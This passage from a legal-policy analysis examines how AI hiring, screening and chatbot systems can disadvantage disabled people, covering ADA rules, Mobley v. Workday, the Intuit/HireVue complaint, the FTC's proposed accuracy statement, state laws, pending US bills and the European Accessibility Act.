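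Training data can make these problems worse. Developers may train a model on the people an employer has already hired, and if few of them are disabled, the data will include few examples of disabled people. Average accuracy figures then hide the resulting errors. Suppose a model misjudges 40% of applicants with a speech disability, who make up 1% of the test set, and 5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 5.35%. Removing all the extra errors would lower that rate by only 0.35 percentage points, so a developer trying to raise average accuracy has little reason to fix them.

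### A cut-off score and the usual tests of bias

Suppose an employer's interview software scores applicants out of 100. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The employer rejects everyone below 65, so about 69% of applicants pass. Now suppose transcription errors lower the scores of applicants with speech disabilities by eight points on average, although their answers are as good as everyone else's. Their average drops to 62, and only 38% pass.

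If eight of the 1,000 applicants have a speech disability, about three will pass instead of the expected five or six. An auditor would calculate that if each of the eight had a 69% chance of passing, three or fewer would pass about 6.5% of the time. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is 5%, so the auditor would report no significant difference, although the software had cut these applicants' chances nearly in half. Many applicants also don't disclose a disability. If only four of the eight had disclosed theirs and two of those passed, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad more than a third of the time.

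Counting all disabled applicants together also hides the effect. Suppose 80 of the 1,000 applicants are disabled, and the software treats all but eight of them normally. The pass rate for disabled applicants is then 66%, against 69% for everyone else. Under the "four-fifths rule", a common test from 1978 federal guidelines, a group's pass rate is a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the best group's rate. Here it is about 96%, and the guidelines do not cover disability discrimination anyway. Aon's case study found that candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to others, but it could have missed an effect like this.

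A vendor that serves hundreds of employers could combine their applicants to get a large enough sample. With 80 speech-disabled applicants instead of eight, the same gap would be clear. But the vendor would have to know who is disabled, and the ADA generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before making a job offer. A vendor can get better evidence by having people with different disabilities record the same answers as other speakers and comparing the scores. This test does not depend on hiring records or on applicants' willingness to disclose a disability.

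### What the ADA requires of a hiring test

Title I of the ADA, which covers employers with 15 or more employees, bans selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the ban protects "an individual", an applicant can rely on it by showing how the test affected her, without proving a statistical disparity. The employer must also show that no reasonable accommodation would have let her meet the standard.

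For the applicant with cerebral palsy, the dispute would be over what the job involves. An employer could probably defend a test of speech fluency for a radio announcer but not for an accounts clerk. A vendor's finding that fluent speakers tend to make good employees would not be enough, because the employer has to justify the criterion for the specific job.

Title I of the ADA has a separate rule for applicants whose disability affects their senses, hands or speech. Employers must choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skill being tested and not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired ability. The rule applies almost exactly to an AI hiring tool that scores an applicant on a faulty transcript of their speech. Employers also may not give medical examinations before a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the Seventh Circuit applied that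 ban to a psychological test that could reveal mental illness, so some automated personality tests may be unlawful regardless of how applicants score.

The duty to accommodate is the most practical protection. An employer must adjust its hiring process for a disability it knows about, for example by offering extra time, human captioning or an interview with a person, unless this would cause undue hardship. But applicants usually have to ask. An applicant who doesn't know that software will score her fluency has no reason to ask for another kind of interview. If she finds out at all, it may be after the deadline for filing a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which is 180 or 300 days depending on the state.

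An applicant who wins her case can get the job and back pay. She can also get damages, capped at $300,000 against the largest employers, but only if the employer discriminated intentionally or refused an accommodation. If the software lowered her score unintentionally and she never asked for an adjustment, she cannot recover damages. Asking for one in writing therefore improves both her chances of winning and the amount she could recover.

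### Housing and credit

The Fair Housing Act bans disability discrimination in renting, buying and home lending. Suppose a man has no recent rental history because he spent three years in a nursing facility, and a landlord's screening software rejects him for it. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the act allows disparate impact claims, so he could argue that the software's rule disproportionately excludes disabled people without good reason. He would then need evidence of the rule's effect on disabled people as a group, which is hard to establish with small numbers. He would do better to ask the landlord, under the act's accommodation duty, to accept other evidence, such as a guarantor or a record of paid bills.

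The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, but not by disability. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance, which includes Social Security and Supplemental Security Income under the official commentary on its regulations. A lender may therefore break the law if its model gives less weight to income from disability benefits, but probably not if the model penalizes medical debt or gaps in work history, even when a disability caused them.

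Disabled borrowers have more protection when they apply for a mortgage than for a car loan or credit card, because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages. Title III of the ADA applies to banks, but courts that separate access to a business from the content of its products, as the Seventh Circuit did in *Doe*, may not let a borrower use it to challenge a credit model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, unlike Title I of the ADA, which lets employers reject applicants without explanation.

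### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company whose platform employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), he alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every application failed. He alleged that one of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, matched the work he was already doing there on contract. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour.

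Some employers also made Mobley take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He argued that such tests are likely to reveal mental health disorders and that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them.

Mobley sued the vendor and none of the employers, so he had to explain why employment law applied to a software company. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory but let the case continue on the agent theory.

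The ADA defines an "employer" to include "any agent of" one, as do the main statutes on race, sex and age discrimination. An employer cannot avoid liability by handing its traditional functions, such as hiring, to someone else. Mobley alleged that Workday had taken over one of those functions by rejecting some candidates and advancing others. He could point to Workday's promise on its website to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court relied heavily on how much the software automated and decided. A vendor whose product only stored and sorted applications would have a stronger defense.

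Under this theory, disabled applicants can sue the developer directly. Customers of a shop with an inaccessible chatbot can rarely do that under Title III. But the judge decided only that the allegations were plausible, and Workday can still show that employers made the decisions. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the plaintiffs have to prove that the software had discriminatory effects.

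Two disability claims remain. Mobley's claim, that the screening tools have an unjustified effect on people with his conditions, has continued since 2024. The other belongs to Jill Hughes, who joined the case later. In March 2026, the judge dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim but gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to correct it, HR Dive reported. Hughes then alleged that hiring algorithms can pick up proxies for disability, such as "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and reject applicants on that basis.

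On June 22, 2026, the judge let Hughes's amended claim stand. Reuters, republished in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), reported that she had refused to dismiss a claim that software weeds out applicants through signs such as gaps in employment. The ruling addressed a narrower question, whether she had given permission for a new theory about proxies for physical disability. Workday argued that she had not, and she found that she had, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. No court has yet decided in this case whether penalizing an employment gap violates the ADA, or whether Workday's software penalizes such gaps. The company says that its tools look only at job qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

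The same order made it easier to sue California vendors under state employment law. The judge relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in discrimination. She held that this liability covers Workday's conduct in California even if the applicant lives elsewhere. The plaintiffs' California claims concern race, sex and age, but the state's employment statute also covers disability, so a disabled applicant from another state could try to sue on the same basis.

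On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify the case as a class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the proposed classes include one for disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on November 10, arguing that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and that each employer decides whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to set them up. It also said the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence both from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

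That comparison is Workday's best point, since it suggests that something other than the software explains the rejections. It is not conclusive, because people who sue over rejections will report rejections from every employer, and only the rejection rates would show a difference. Rejection is also normal. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs, citing testimony from a Workday witness, put the platform's 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

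Workday is also asking the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim. It says the data it handed over contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyze age. Disability will probably be at least as hard to analyze, because a resume usually gives a graduation year and almost never a diagnosis. The disability class faces another difficulty because someone with depression who did badly on a personality test was not harmed in the same way as someone with an employment gap after cancer treatment. The plaintiffs' best common question may be whether the software uses employment gaps.

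Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she refuses to certify the classes, Mobley and Hughes can still pursue their own claims, but Workday would face much less pressure.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Mobley has to infer what the software did to him, but D.K., a Deaf and Indigenous woman who worked seasonally for the tax software company Intuit, knows much more about how her employer assessed her. On March 19, 2025, the ACLU and other groups filed a complaint on her behalf against Intuit and HireVue with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division. The ACLU gives her account in detail.

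D.K. speaks English with a deaf accent and uses American Sign Language. After she started at Intuit in 2019, one of her performance measures was unexpectedly low. Intuit's software for checking how closely she followed a script on customer calls had misinterpreted her accent and recorded her as departing from the script. Her managers said they could not correct the measure, so Intuit moved her from phone calls to chat. She later spent three tax seasons as a Tax Expert Lead, supporting a team of about 400 associates and earning a bonus each year.

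In 2023, D.K. warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The following spring, D.K.'s manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to Seasonal Manager, and Intuit sent her a HireVue interview. She knew that the platform did not subtitle some of its spoken instructions and questions, so she asked for human captioning, which Intuit did not provide. After rejecting her, Intuit told her to be more concise, adapt her communication style and "practice active listening", according to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025).

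The allegation about scoring may fail. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this interview. Intuit denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, the rejection came from a person or some other process, and the research on speech recognition errors is mostly irrelevant to it.

D.K.'s captioning claim does not depend on who or what scored the interview, so she would not have to prove anything about an algorithm. She asked for a specific adjustment, Intuit knew she was deaf, and she says she had to answer questions she might not have been able to follow. Intuit could argue that other captions were adequate. The captioning claim is also the one for which Title I allows damages.

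The ACLU argues that HireVue is also liable as an employment agency, an agent of the employer and an indirect employer, and that it aided Intuit's discrimination under Colorado law. The agent theory is the one that succeeded at the early stage in *Mobley*. HireVue would have a stronger defense than Workday if its software only recorded the interview and Intuit's staff judged it. Neither government agency appears to have announced a decision on the complaint.

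### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, when Workday tried to have his case dismissed. It cited its own guidance on how hiring software can violate the ADA and the race and sex discrimination statute, but later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In the part on disability, the EEOC had explained that software can screen out a disabled person even if a vendor has tested it for bias, because disabilities vary so much.

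On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability under any statute or regulation. The order is mainly about race and sex, but this instruction is not limited to them. That September, the EEOC reportedly told its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact.

The order cannot repeal the ADA. The statute itself bans criteria that screen out disabled people, and in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003) the Supreme Court recognized that the ADA allows disparate impact claims. Mobley's disability claim has survived for that reason. An applicant must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but if the agency declines to act, she can request a letter that lets her go to court.

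When the EEOC doesn't pursue a charge, the applicant loses an investigator. The agency can demand a vendor's scores, settings and test results before anyone sues, while an applicant acting alone has to persuade a judge that her claim is plausible before she sees any of them. The EEOC is more likely to pursue a charge about a refused accommodation or a test that screened out a particular person, because neither requires a comparison between groups. State agencies can still investigate under their own laws.

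### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The administration has also tried to limit state laws on AI discrimination. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners had approved 2–0. The reasoning, as set out in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), is an application of ordinary deception law:

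1. AI companies have told users, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to achieve what users ask for and would expect.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate output, within the limits of the technology.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, misleads them.
4. An attempt to comply with state law is no excuse, because Section 5 does not depend on the company's motive.
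5. A state law that requires companies to deceive users conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it.

The FTC is targeting deliberate steering. Ordinary errors, including invented facts, do not count as deception, though a company could still deceive users about how often they happen. The FTC's main example of a state law that encourages such steering is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. In its announcement, the FTC argued that federal law implicitly overrides a state law of this kind wherever the two conflict.

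The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, objects that the FTC treats every attempt to reduce bias as an ideological distortion that makes a system less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says this contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposed policy statement, and EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) also objected to it.

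Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that accuracy is poorly defined for language models. Their argument is strong for hiring, because a score of 62 is a prediction of how someone will perform, and the employer will never learn how the people it rejected would have done. But if the score came from a bad transcript, correcting the transcript brings the output closer to the truth.

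Arnold & Porter expects companies to raise free speech objections and to complain that the FTC's policy statement leaves terms such as "accuracy" and "ideological objectives" undefined. States will probably contest its preemption claim. A state can require a company to test for discrimination or explain a decision without requiring it to deceive anyone. The FTC might reply that liability for unequal results pushes developers to make hidden adjustments, but to accept that argument, courts would have to accept a great deal of speculation about how developers will behave. A policy statement also does not bind courts or create new legal duties.

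The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and comments closed on July 31. It was still a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have finalized it since.

### Adjusting a model for disabled people

If the FTC adopts the statement, many changes that help disabled applicants would still be safe. Training a speech recognizer on impaired speech, as Moure and colleagues did, makes its transcripts more accurate. Giving an applicant extra time at the employer's request doesn't deceive anyone, because the employer knows about it.

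The law is less clear about telling a resume screener to ignore employment gaps. If gaps slightly predict who will leave a job early, removing them makes the model a little worse at what the employer bought it for, and a vendor that didn't disclose the change might be steering the output in the FTC's sense. But the ADA may require the change if the employer cannot justify using gaps for the job. The FTC's preemption argument concerns state laws, and a policy statement cannot override another federal statute. The vendor's safest course would be to make the change and tell its customers.

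Adding points to disabled applicants' scores comes closest to what the FTC describes. Federal law bans employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, but the ADA has no such ban and does not let nondisabled people sue because an employer favored someone with a disability. The adjustment could therefore be lawful under discrimination law but still deceptive if the vendor hid it from the employer.

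Disclosure solves most of this if users notice it. Under the proposal, a line in the terms of service may not be enough. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the statement requires clear, conspicuous and repeated disclosures. For example, a vendor might print "This score does not take employment gaps into account" beside every ranking. Arnold & Porter doubts that a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

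Disclosure can also harm disabled applicants. A recruiter who reads that the software ignores employment gaps can look for them by hand. A note on one person's score, such as "extra points added for disability", would reveal a disability the applicant may have wanted to keep private. Vendors' notices should therefore describe adjustments that apply to everyone and leave out individual accommodations.

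Vendors that fix nothing face a separate risk under Section 5 of the FTC Act if they advertise fairness without evidence, as the FTC alleged IntelliVision did. Describing specifically what the vendor tested and changed would reduce both risks.

### Colorado and the other states

As enacted in May 2024, Colorado's AI Act was the broadest state law on automated decisions. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including on the basis of disability, in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. Deployers had to assess a system's effects every year, tell people about its use, explain adverse decisions, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

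After businesses objected to the cost, the legislature postponed the Act, then replaced it in 2026 before it had taken effect. The narrower replacement, due to apply from January 2027, drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments. It concentrates on notice, explanation, correction of wrong data and human review. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC still objects that AI companies could be liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products.

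The replacement drops the yearly assessment but keeps the explanation and human review, which are more useful to disabled people. As the cut-off example shows, a yearly assessment that compared group averages could easily miss the eight applicants with speech disabilities. An explanation and a human reviewer give a rejected applicant the chance to say that the transcript was wrong. However, fewer companies will look for such faults before they reject anyone.

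Other places have chosen different approaches.

| Place | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 2023 | A yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates; the audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability |
| California | October 2025 | Employment regulations warn that tools measuring traits such as reaction time may discriminate against disabled people, and that employers may have to accommodate them |
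| Illinois | January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, including disabled people, and must give notice |
| Texas | January 2026 | A ban on AI that someone develops or uses with intent to discriminate; an unequal effect alone does not prove intent |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Employers may not use AI as a defense to a discrimination claim |

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls Connecticut's provision the strictest on employer liability in any state. Blaming the software is already a weak defense for an employer under the ADA, and New Jersey's civil rights agency interprets its own statute the same way, so the provision may change less than Mills's description suggests. It does save applicants from having to argue the point.

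New York City's law sets penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, which can accumulate daily. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city was enforcing the law poorly. Even with better enforcement, the law would not produce data on disabled applicants. It helps them mainly by requiring notice. Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool and explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. The law does not require employers to offer an alternative process, so if an employer refuses a disabled candidate's request for one, the candidate has to rely on the ADA or state disability law.

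## What existing law leaves uncovered, and proposals to fill it

Existing law leaves six gaps for disabled people who use AI products:

- No federal regulation tells private businesses which technical standard to meet.
- Companies that build AI products rarely owe a direct duty to the people who use them through a shop, clinic or other business.
- WCAG has testable criteria for web pages but none for how well a system understands speech or holds a conversation.
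- A person who wins a federal suit over an inaccessible product usually gets no compensation.
- Sellers do not have to disclose how accessible their products are.
- An update can take away access after someone has paid, and the company may be able to end a lawsuit by restoring it.

Two bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. The *Websites and Software Applications Accessibility Act of 2025*, introduced in the House, would cover websites and apps. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* would cover automated systems that affect jobs, housing, health care and other important matters.

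Neither the House accessibility bill nor the AI Civil Rights Act had left committee by September 2026. The accessibility bill has five Republican and seven Democratic sponsors and has been in committee since May 2025, according to LegiScan's *US HB3417*. Three Democratic senators introduced a nearly identical bill, the *Websites and Software Applications Accessibility Act of 2026*, in March 2026. Earlier versions failed in 2022 and 2023, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold (2022). The AI Civil Rights Act was introduced in both chambers in December 2025, and LegiScan's *US SB3308* lists only Democratic sponsors for the Senate version. All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

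### A standard for private businesses

A lawyer cannot tell a clothing retailer exactly what its new chat window must do to comply with the law. The lawyer can recommend WCAG 2.1 Level AA, because courts usually look to WCAG, but a judge may not accept that version or treat it as sufficient. The DOJ's web rule does not bind private retailers, nor does a settlement with another retailer. If the retailer sells only online, it is unclear whether the ADA applies, because the appeals courts disagree. Nakata concluded from the August 2026 cases that the result depends on where the plaintiff files.

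The accessibility bill would settle the question of premises by requiring public accommodations to make their websites and apps accessible whether or not they have a physical location. It also covers employers, state and local governments, and organizations that offer exams or courses for education or professional licensing.

The bill's definition of "accessible" starts with WCAG's four principles. It also requires that disabled people be able to get the same information and complete the same transactions as others, with the same privacy, independence and ease of use, and be able "to communicate and to be understood as effectively as" others. A business could still argue that compliance would be an undue burden or would fundamentally alter what it offers.

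The bill leaves the choice of technical standard to regulators. The DOJ would have to propose a standard within 12 months of enactment and adopt it within 24, and the EEOC would have to do the same for employers. Both agencies would have to update their rules every three years. The standards would have to protect disabled people at least as well as existing ADA rules do, so the minimum is currently WCAG 2.1 Level AA. That minimum would fall if the DOJ weakened its rule for governments. Senate Democrats objected in June 2026 to the administration's efforts to revise and delay that rule (Office of Tammy Duckworth, 2026).

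Congress could instead write WCAG into the statute. The Online Accessibility Act, a 2021 bill described in Perkins Coie's *New Bill Seeks To Establish Digital Accessibility Requirements for Websites and Apps*, would have done that for consumer-facing websites and apps. Businesses would have known immediately what to build, but only Congress could have replaced the standard when it became outdated.

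The accessibility bill depends on agencies that have been slow. The DOJ began work on web rules for private businesses in 2010, abandoned it in 2017, and did not finish its rule for governments until 2024. The bill's duty to be accessible would also begin 12 months after enactment, a year before the final standard is due. During that year, the retailer's lawyer would have the same difficulty as now, with more money at stake.

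Small businesses would fare worse because the detailed rules would not apply to them until three years after the DOJ issued them, but the text does not postpone the general duty. If the DOJ met its deadline, a small business could face suits under the broad definition for four years before the rules applied to it. Congress could fix this by starting the duty and the rules on the same date.

An accessibility standard also has to be enforced. Federal agencies have had one for years, but *Federal Accessibility*, a November 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that they do not consistently meet disabled people's technology needs.

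### Developers that sell through other businesses

A blind woman cannot book an appointment through the chat assistant on her dentist's website. The dentist licenses the assistant from a software company that supplies 2,000 other practices and has declined to fix it. She can sue the dentist but probably not the software company, and the FTC could pursue the company only for deception or unfairness.

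The accessibility bill would create a duty for "commercial providers", meaning companies that design, develop or change websites or apps for a covered business or public body. They could not supply an inaccessible product or alter a product in a way that made it inaccessible. The dentist could complain to the DOJ or sue the vendor directly, even if the contract did not mention accessibility. This would help small businesses, which mostly buy their software and cannot repair it.

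It is less clear whether the patient herself could sue the vendor. The section on employment expressly mentions employees who allege a violation by a commercial provider. The equivalent section on customers mentions only covered businesses, and a vendor would argue that Congress intended the difference.

The bill never mentions AI, and three kinds of AI company might escape it:

- A company that supplies only the language model behind a chat window could say that it provides neither a website nor an app. That is reasonable when the fault is an unlabeled button, but less so when the model tells a blind user to press "the green button".
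- A company that runs a voice agent on ordinary phone lines could say the same, because the caller opens no web page and installs no app.
- A company that sells an assistant directly to the public would have to be a public accommodation. The bill removes the need for premises but keeps the ADA's twelve categories, so a subscriber would still have to persuade a court that the company is a "service establishment".

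Congress could close the last of these by adding companies that offer software to the public to the list of covered businesses.

Congress could also update the 2010 communications act, which already puts a duty on makers but does not cover conversations with a machine. Senators Markey and Luján introduced an update in April 2026, the *Communications, Video, and Technology Accessibility Act of 2026*. The American Council of the Blind (2026) describes it as a way to modernize the rules on communications and video. The bill would help chatbot users only if it also changed which exchanges count as electronic messaging.

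### A subscription that stops working

A blind translator wants to buy a $240 annual subscription to an AI assistant. She compares two products, and neither company has published anything about accessibility. She chooses one after a free trial in which it works well with her screen reader. In the third month, an update removes the names of several buttons, and she loses $6,000 of work before another update restores them in the seventh month.

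No law required either company to tell her how accessible its product was or how often updates had broken it. Deception law is little help because neither company had made a claim. Oregon's duty to disclose known defects would not help either, because the product had no such defect when she bought it.

Existing law also gives her little after the update. Even if Title III of the ADA covers the company, it gives her no damages, and the repair may end her case. A state consumer protection statute might return part of the $240. The FTC's refunds in the accessiBe case were for deceived buyers, and she was not deceived.

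She would have much stronger remedies under the accessibility bill if it covered the company. She could seek compensatory and punitive damages as well as legal fees, so she would still have a claim for the four months without labels even if the company restored them. She could sue without first complaining to an agency. The DOJ could also seek damages for affected people and a civil penalty, although the bill sets no amount.

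The bill would not help her before she bought the product, because it would require the DOJ and the EEOC to publish their settlements but would not require companies to publish accessibility information. Congress could require anyone who sells software to the public to publish a conformance report and update it after each major release. Many vendors already prepare these reports for government buyers, so the extra cost would be small. The FTC could then act against false entries, and companies would no longer gain an advantage by publishing nothing.

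### Standards for speech and generated answers

An insurer adds a voice assistant to its app for reporting accidents. The app meets WCAG 2.1 Level AA, including its requirements for button names and text contrast. A customer with dysarthria tries to report a crash, but the assistant interrupts her and records the wrong policy number. She can argue that the insurer failed to communicate effectively, but her expert has no criterion to test the assistant against. WCAG's requirement for adjustable time limits might apply to a system that treats every pause as the end of a sentence, but WCAG sets no minimum for how often the system must understand her.

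W3C, which publishes WCAG, is working on a successor with a wider scope. *WCAG 3 Introduction* explains that the name will change from "Web Content Accessibility Guidelines" to "W3C Accessibility Guidelines" because the new version covers more than content. LoPresti (2026) reports that the March 2026 working draft has 44 guidelines and 181 provisions. He advises against citing the draft in contracts, and W3C warns in its status notice that other documents may replace the draft at any time.

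The WCAG 3.0 draft is a long way from something a regulator could enforce. Its requirements move through exploratory, developing, refining and mature stages (Deque's *W3C unveils 174 new outcomes for WCAG 3.0*), and W3C says the current draft contains those that have reached the developing stage. AbilityNet expects no final version before 2028 (*WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026*). That may be optimistic, since at a January 2026 meeting of the working group, one member doubted that the group could reach "Candidate Recommendation", a stage before completion, within four years (HTML Accessibility's *LAST WEEK IN WAI #3*).

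W3C has not settled how a product would pass, either. LoPresti describes levels called Bronze, Silver and Gold, while W3C's introduction describes numbered tiers and leaves open how many supplemental requirements the higher ones would need. Some tiers also count "assertions", which are documented statements about what an organization did, such as testing with disabled users. Assertions could suit voice products, since a regulator can check whether a company tested its assistant with people who stutter even if nobody agrees on a passing score. But the assistant may still have done badly in the test.

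Regulators could use W3C's Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines sooner because they have been complete since 2015. They set testable criteria for software that creates web content, including a requirement that automatically generated content be accessible, and they fit the coding agents that Huq and colleagues tested. W3C has also drafted a document on the needs of people who use natural language interfaces, but it does not set pass-or-fail tests.

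A rule for speech recognition could set a maximum word error rate, but the limit would have to apply separately to each severity of speech impairment, because an average would hide the worst failures. Suppose a service had error rates of 2% for mild dysarthria and 51% for severe dysarthria, close to the best results that Alsayegh and Masood found. If 90% of the test recordings came from mildly affected speakers and the rest from severely affected speakers, the service would average 6.9%, which looks acceptable. Current services might all fail to meet the limit for severe dysarthria.

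A simpler rule would require every voice system to offer another way to complete the same task, such as typing or speaking to a person. A regulator could test compliance in a few minutes, and the alternative would work even if the software understood speech badly. The rule would be second-best for people who cannot type easily, so it should supplement limits on error rates where developers can meet them.

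### Testing AI systems before release

The AI Civil Rights Act would cover some of what the accessibility bill misses. Representative Yvette Clarke's September 2025 text, which preceded the bill's introduction, defines a "covered algorithm" to include AI and similarly complex software that makes an important decision, helps a person make one, or produces or ranks information that is integral to one. The decision must fall in a listed area, which include employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and access to businesses open to the public, with or without a physical location.

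A pharmacy's AI phone agent would probably qualify, because it affects whether callers can get their medicine. An unlabeled button on the pharmacy's website would not, because no algorithm causes the problem. The two bills therefore cover different failures, although both would apply to many products.

The bill would prohibit developers and deployers from offering or using a covered algorithm that unjustifiably disadvantages "an individual or group of individuals" because of disability or another protected trait. Because the bill protects individuals as well as groups, people with rare disabilities would not need to prove a statistical difference, as is true under the ADA's rule on hiring tests. The company would have to show that the practice was necessary for a legitimate purpose, and it would still lose if another practice could serve that purpose with less harm.

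Developers and deployers would also have to evaluate a system before release:

1. The company assesses whether the system could plausibly cause harm.
2. If it finds no plausible harm, it records its reasons and sends them to the FTC.
3. If it finds plausible harm, it hires an independent auditor to examine the system's design, data, test results and possible unequal effects.
4. Within 30 days of a full evaluation, the company sends it to the FTC and publishes a summary.

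A material change would require a new evaluation limited to the effects of the change. Deployers would also have to assess the system every year. If an update made the pharmacy's agent more likely to interrupt people who stutter, someone would have to look for that effect before release, provided the update counted as material.

The first step is weak because a company that has never thought about stuttering could honestly record that it expects no harm, and no auditor would then see the system. The FTC would have two years to specify what companies must consider in this evaluation, and it could require them to test with particular groups of disabled people. Otherwise the evaluation might wrongly leave out disability, as New York City's bias audits do.

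The bill would require the FTC to write rules within two years on when people may opt out of a covered algorithm and have a human handle the matter, so the pharmacy's callers would not immediately gain a right to reach a person. Separate rules would let people appeal a decision to a human. The FTC would have to consider the feasibility of a human alternative and the harm it could prevent. Because an FTC that disliked the law could write narrow rules, Congress would do better to guarantee a human alternative for health care and other essential services in the statute.

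The private remedy is much stronger than any the ADA offers. A successful plaintiff could receive triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. If a pharmacy's agent unlawfully failed 300 callers once each, the company could owe $4.5 million before fees. Arbitration clauses and bans on class actions would not apply. The FTC could treat a violation as a breach of one of its own rules, so it could seek penalties for a first violation and obtain refunds more easily.

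These terms also make the bill hard to pass. It would impose liability for unequal results, a kind of liability that the Trump administration has told agencies to stop enforcing. Government Executive (2025) reported that sponsors reintroduced the bill because of the threat to state AI laws. Its supporters include EPIC and the group Deaf Equality, according to the Office of Ed Markey.

### The European Accessibility Act

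European Union law already gives makers some of the duties missing from US law. The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive that member states had to apply from June 28, 2025, covers specified products and services. The products include computers, smartphones, their operating systems, payment terminals and e-readers. The services include online shopping, consumer banking, phone and messaging services, e-books, and parts of passenger transport and television.

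Manufacturers must design covered products to meet accessibility requirements, assess them, document the results and apply the CE mark, as they would for safety rules. Products that use speech must also offer an alternative to it. Service providers must explain publicly how their services meet the requirements and keep those services compliant as they change. Both manufacturers and service providers must correct failures and report them to national authorities. The blind translator would benefit from the duties on disclosure and updates, which the American accessibility bill lacks or leaves to lawsuits.

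The directive doesn't list AI services, so coverage depends on what the AI is part of:

| AI product | Does the European Accessibility Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot on an online shop | Probably yes, as part of online shopping |
| Bank's voice agent for consumers | Probably yes, as part of consumer banking |
| Assistant built into a phone's operating system | Probably yes, as part of the product |
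| Pharmacy phone agent that takes refill requests | Probably no, because online shopping means websites and apps |
| Subscription to a standalone AI assistant | Sign-up and payment pages yes; the assistant itself is uncertain |

The EU's separate AI Act will fill part of this gap. When its rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers of AI for hiring and other sensitive uses will have to meet the EU's accessibility requirements.

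The European model is weaker on compensation. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The directive lets consumers go to court but leaves remedies to national law. Germany, for example, allows fines of up to €100,000, but the money does not go to the excluded customer. Service providers with fewer than ten employees are exempt if their yearly turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million, and some older contracts can continue until 2030. Enforcement began less than two years ago, so there is little evidence yet on whether products have improved.

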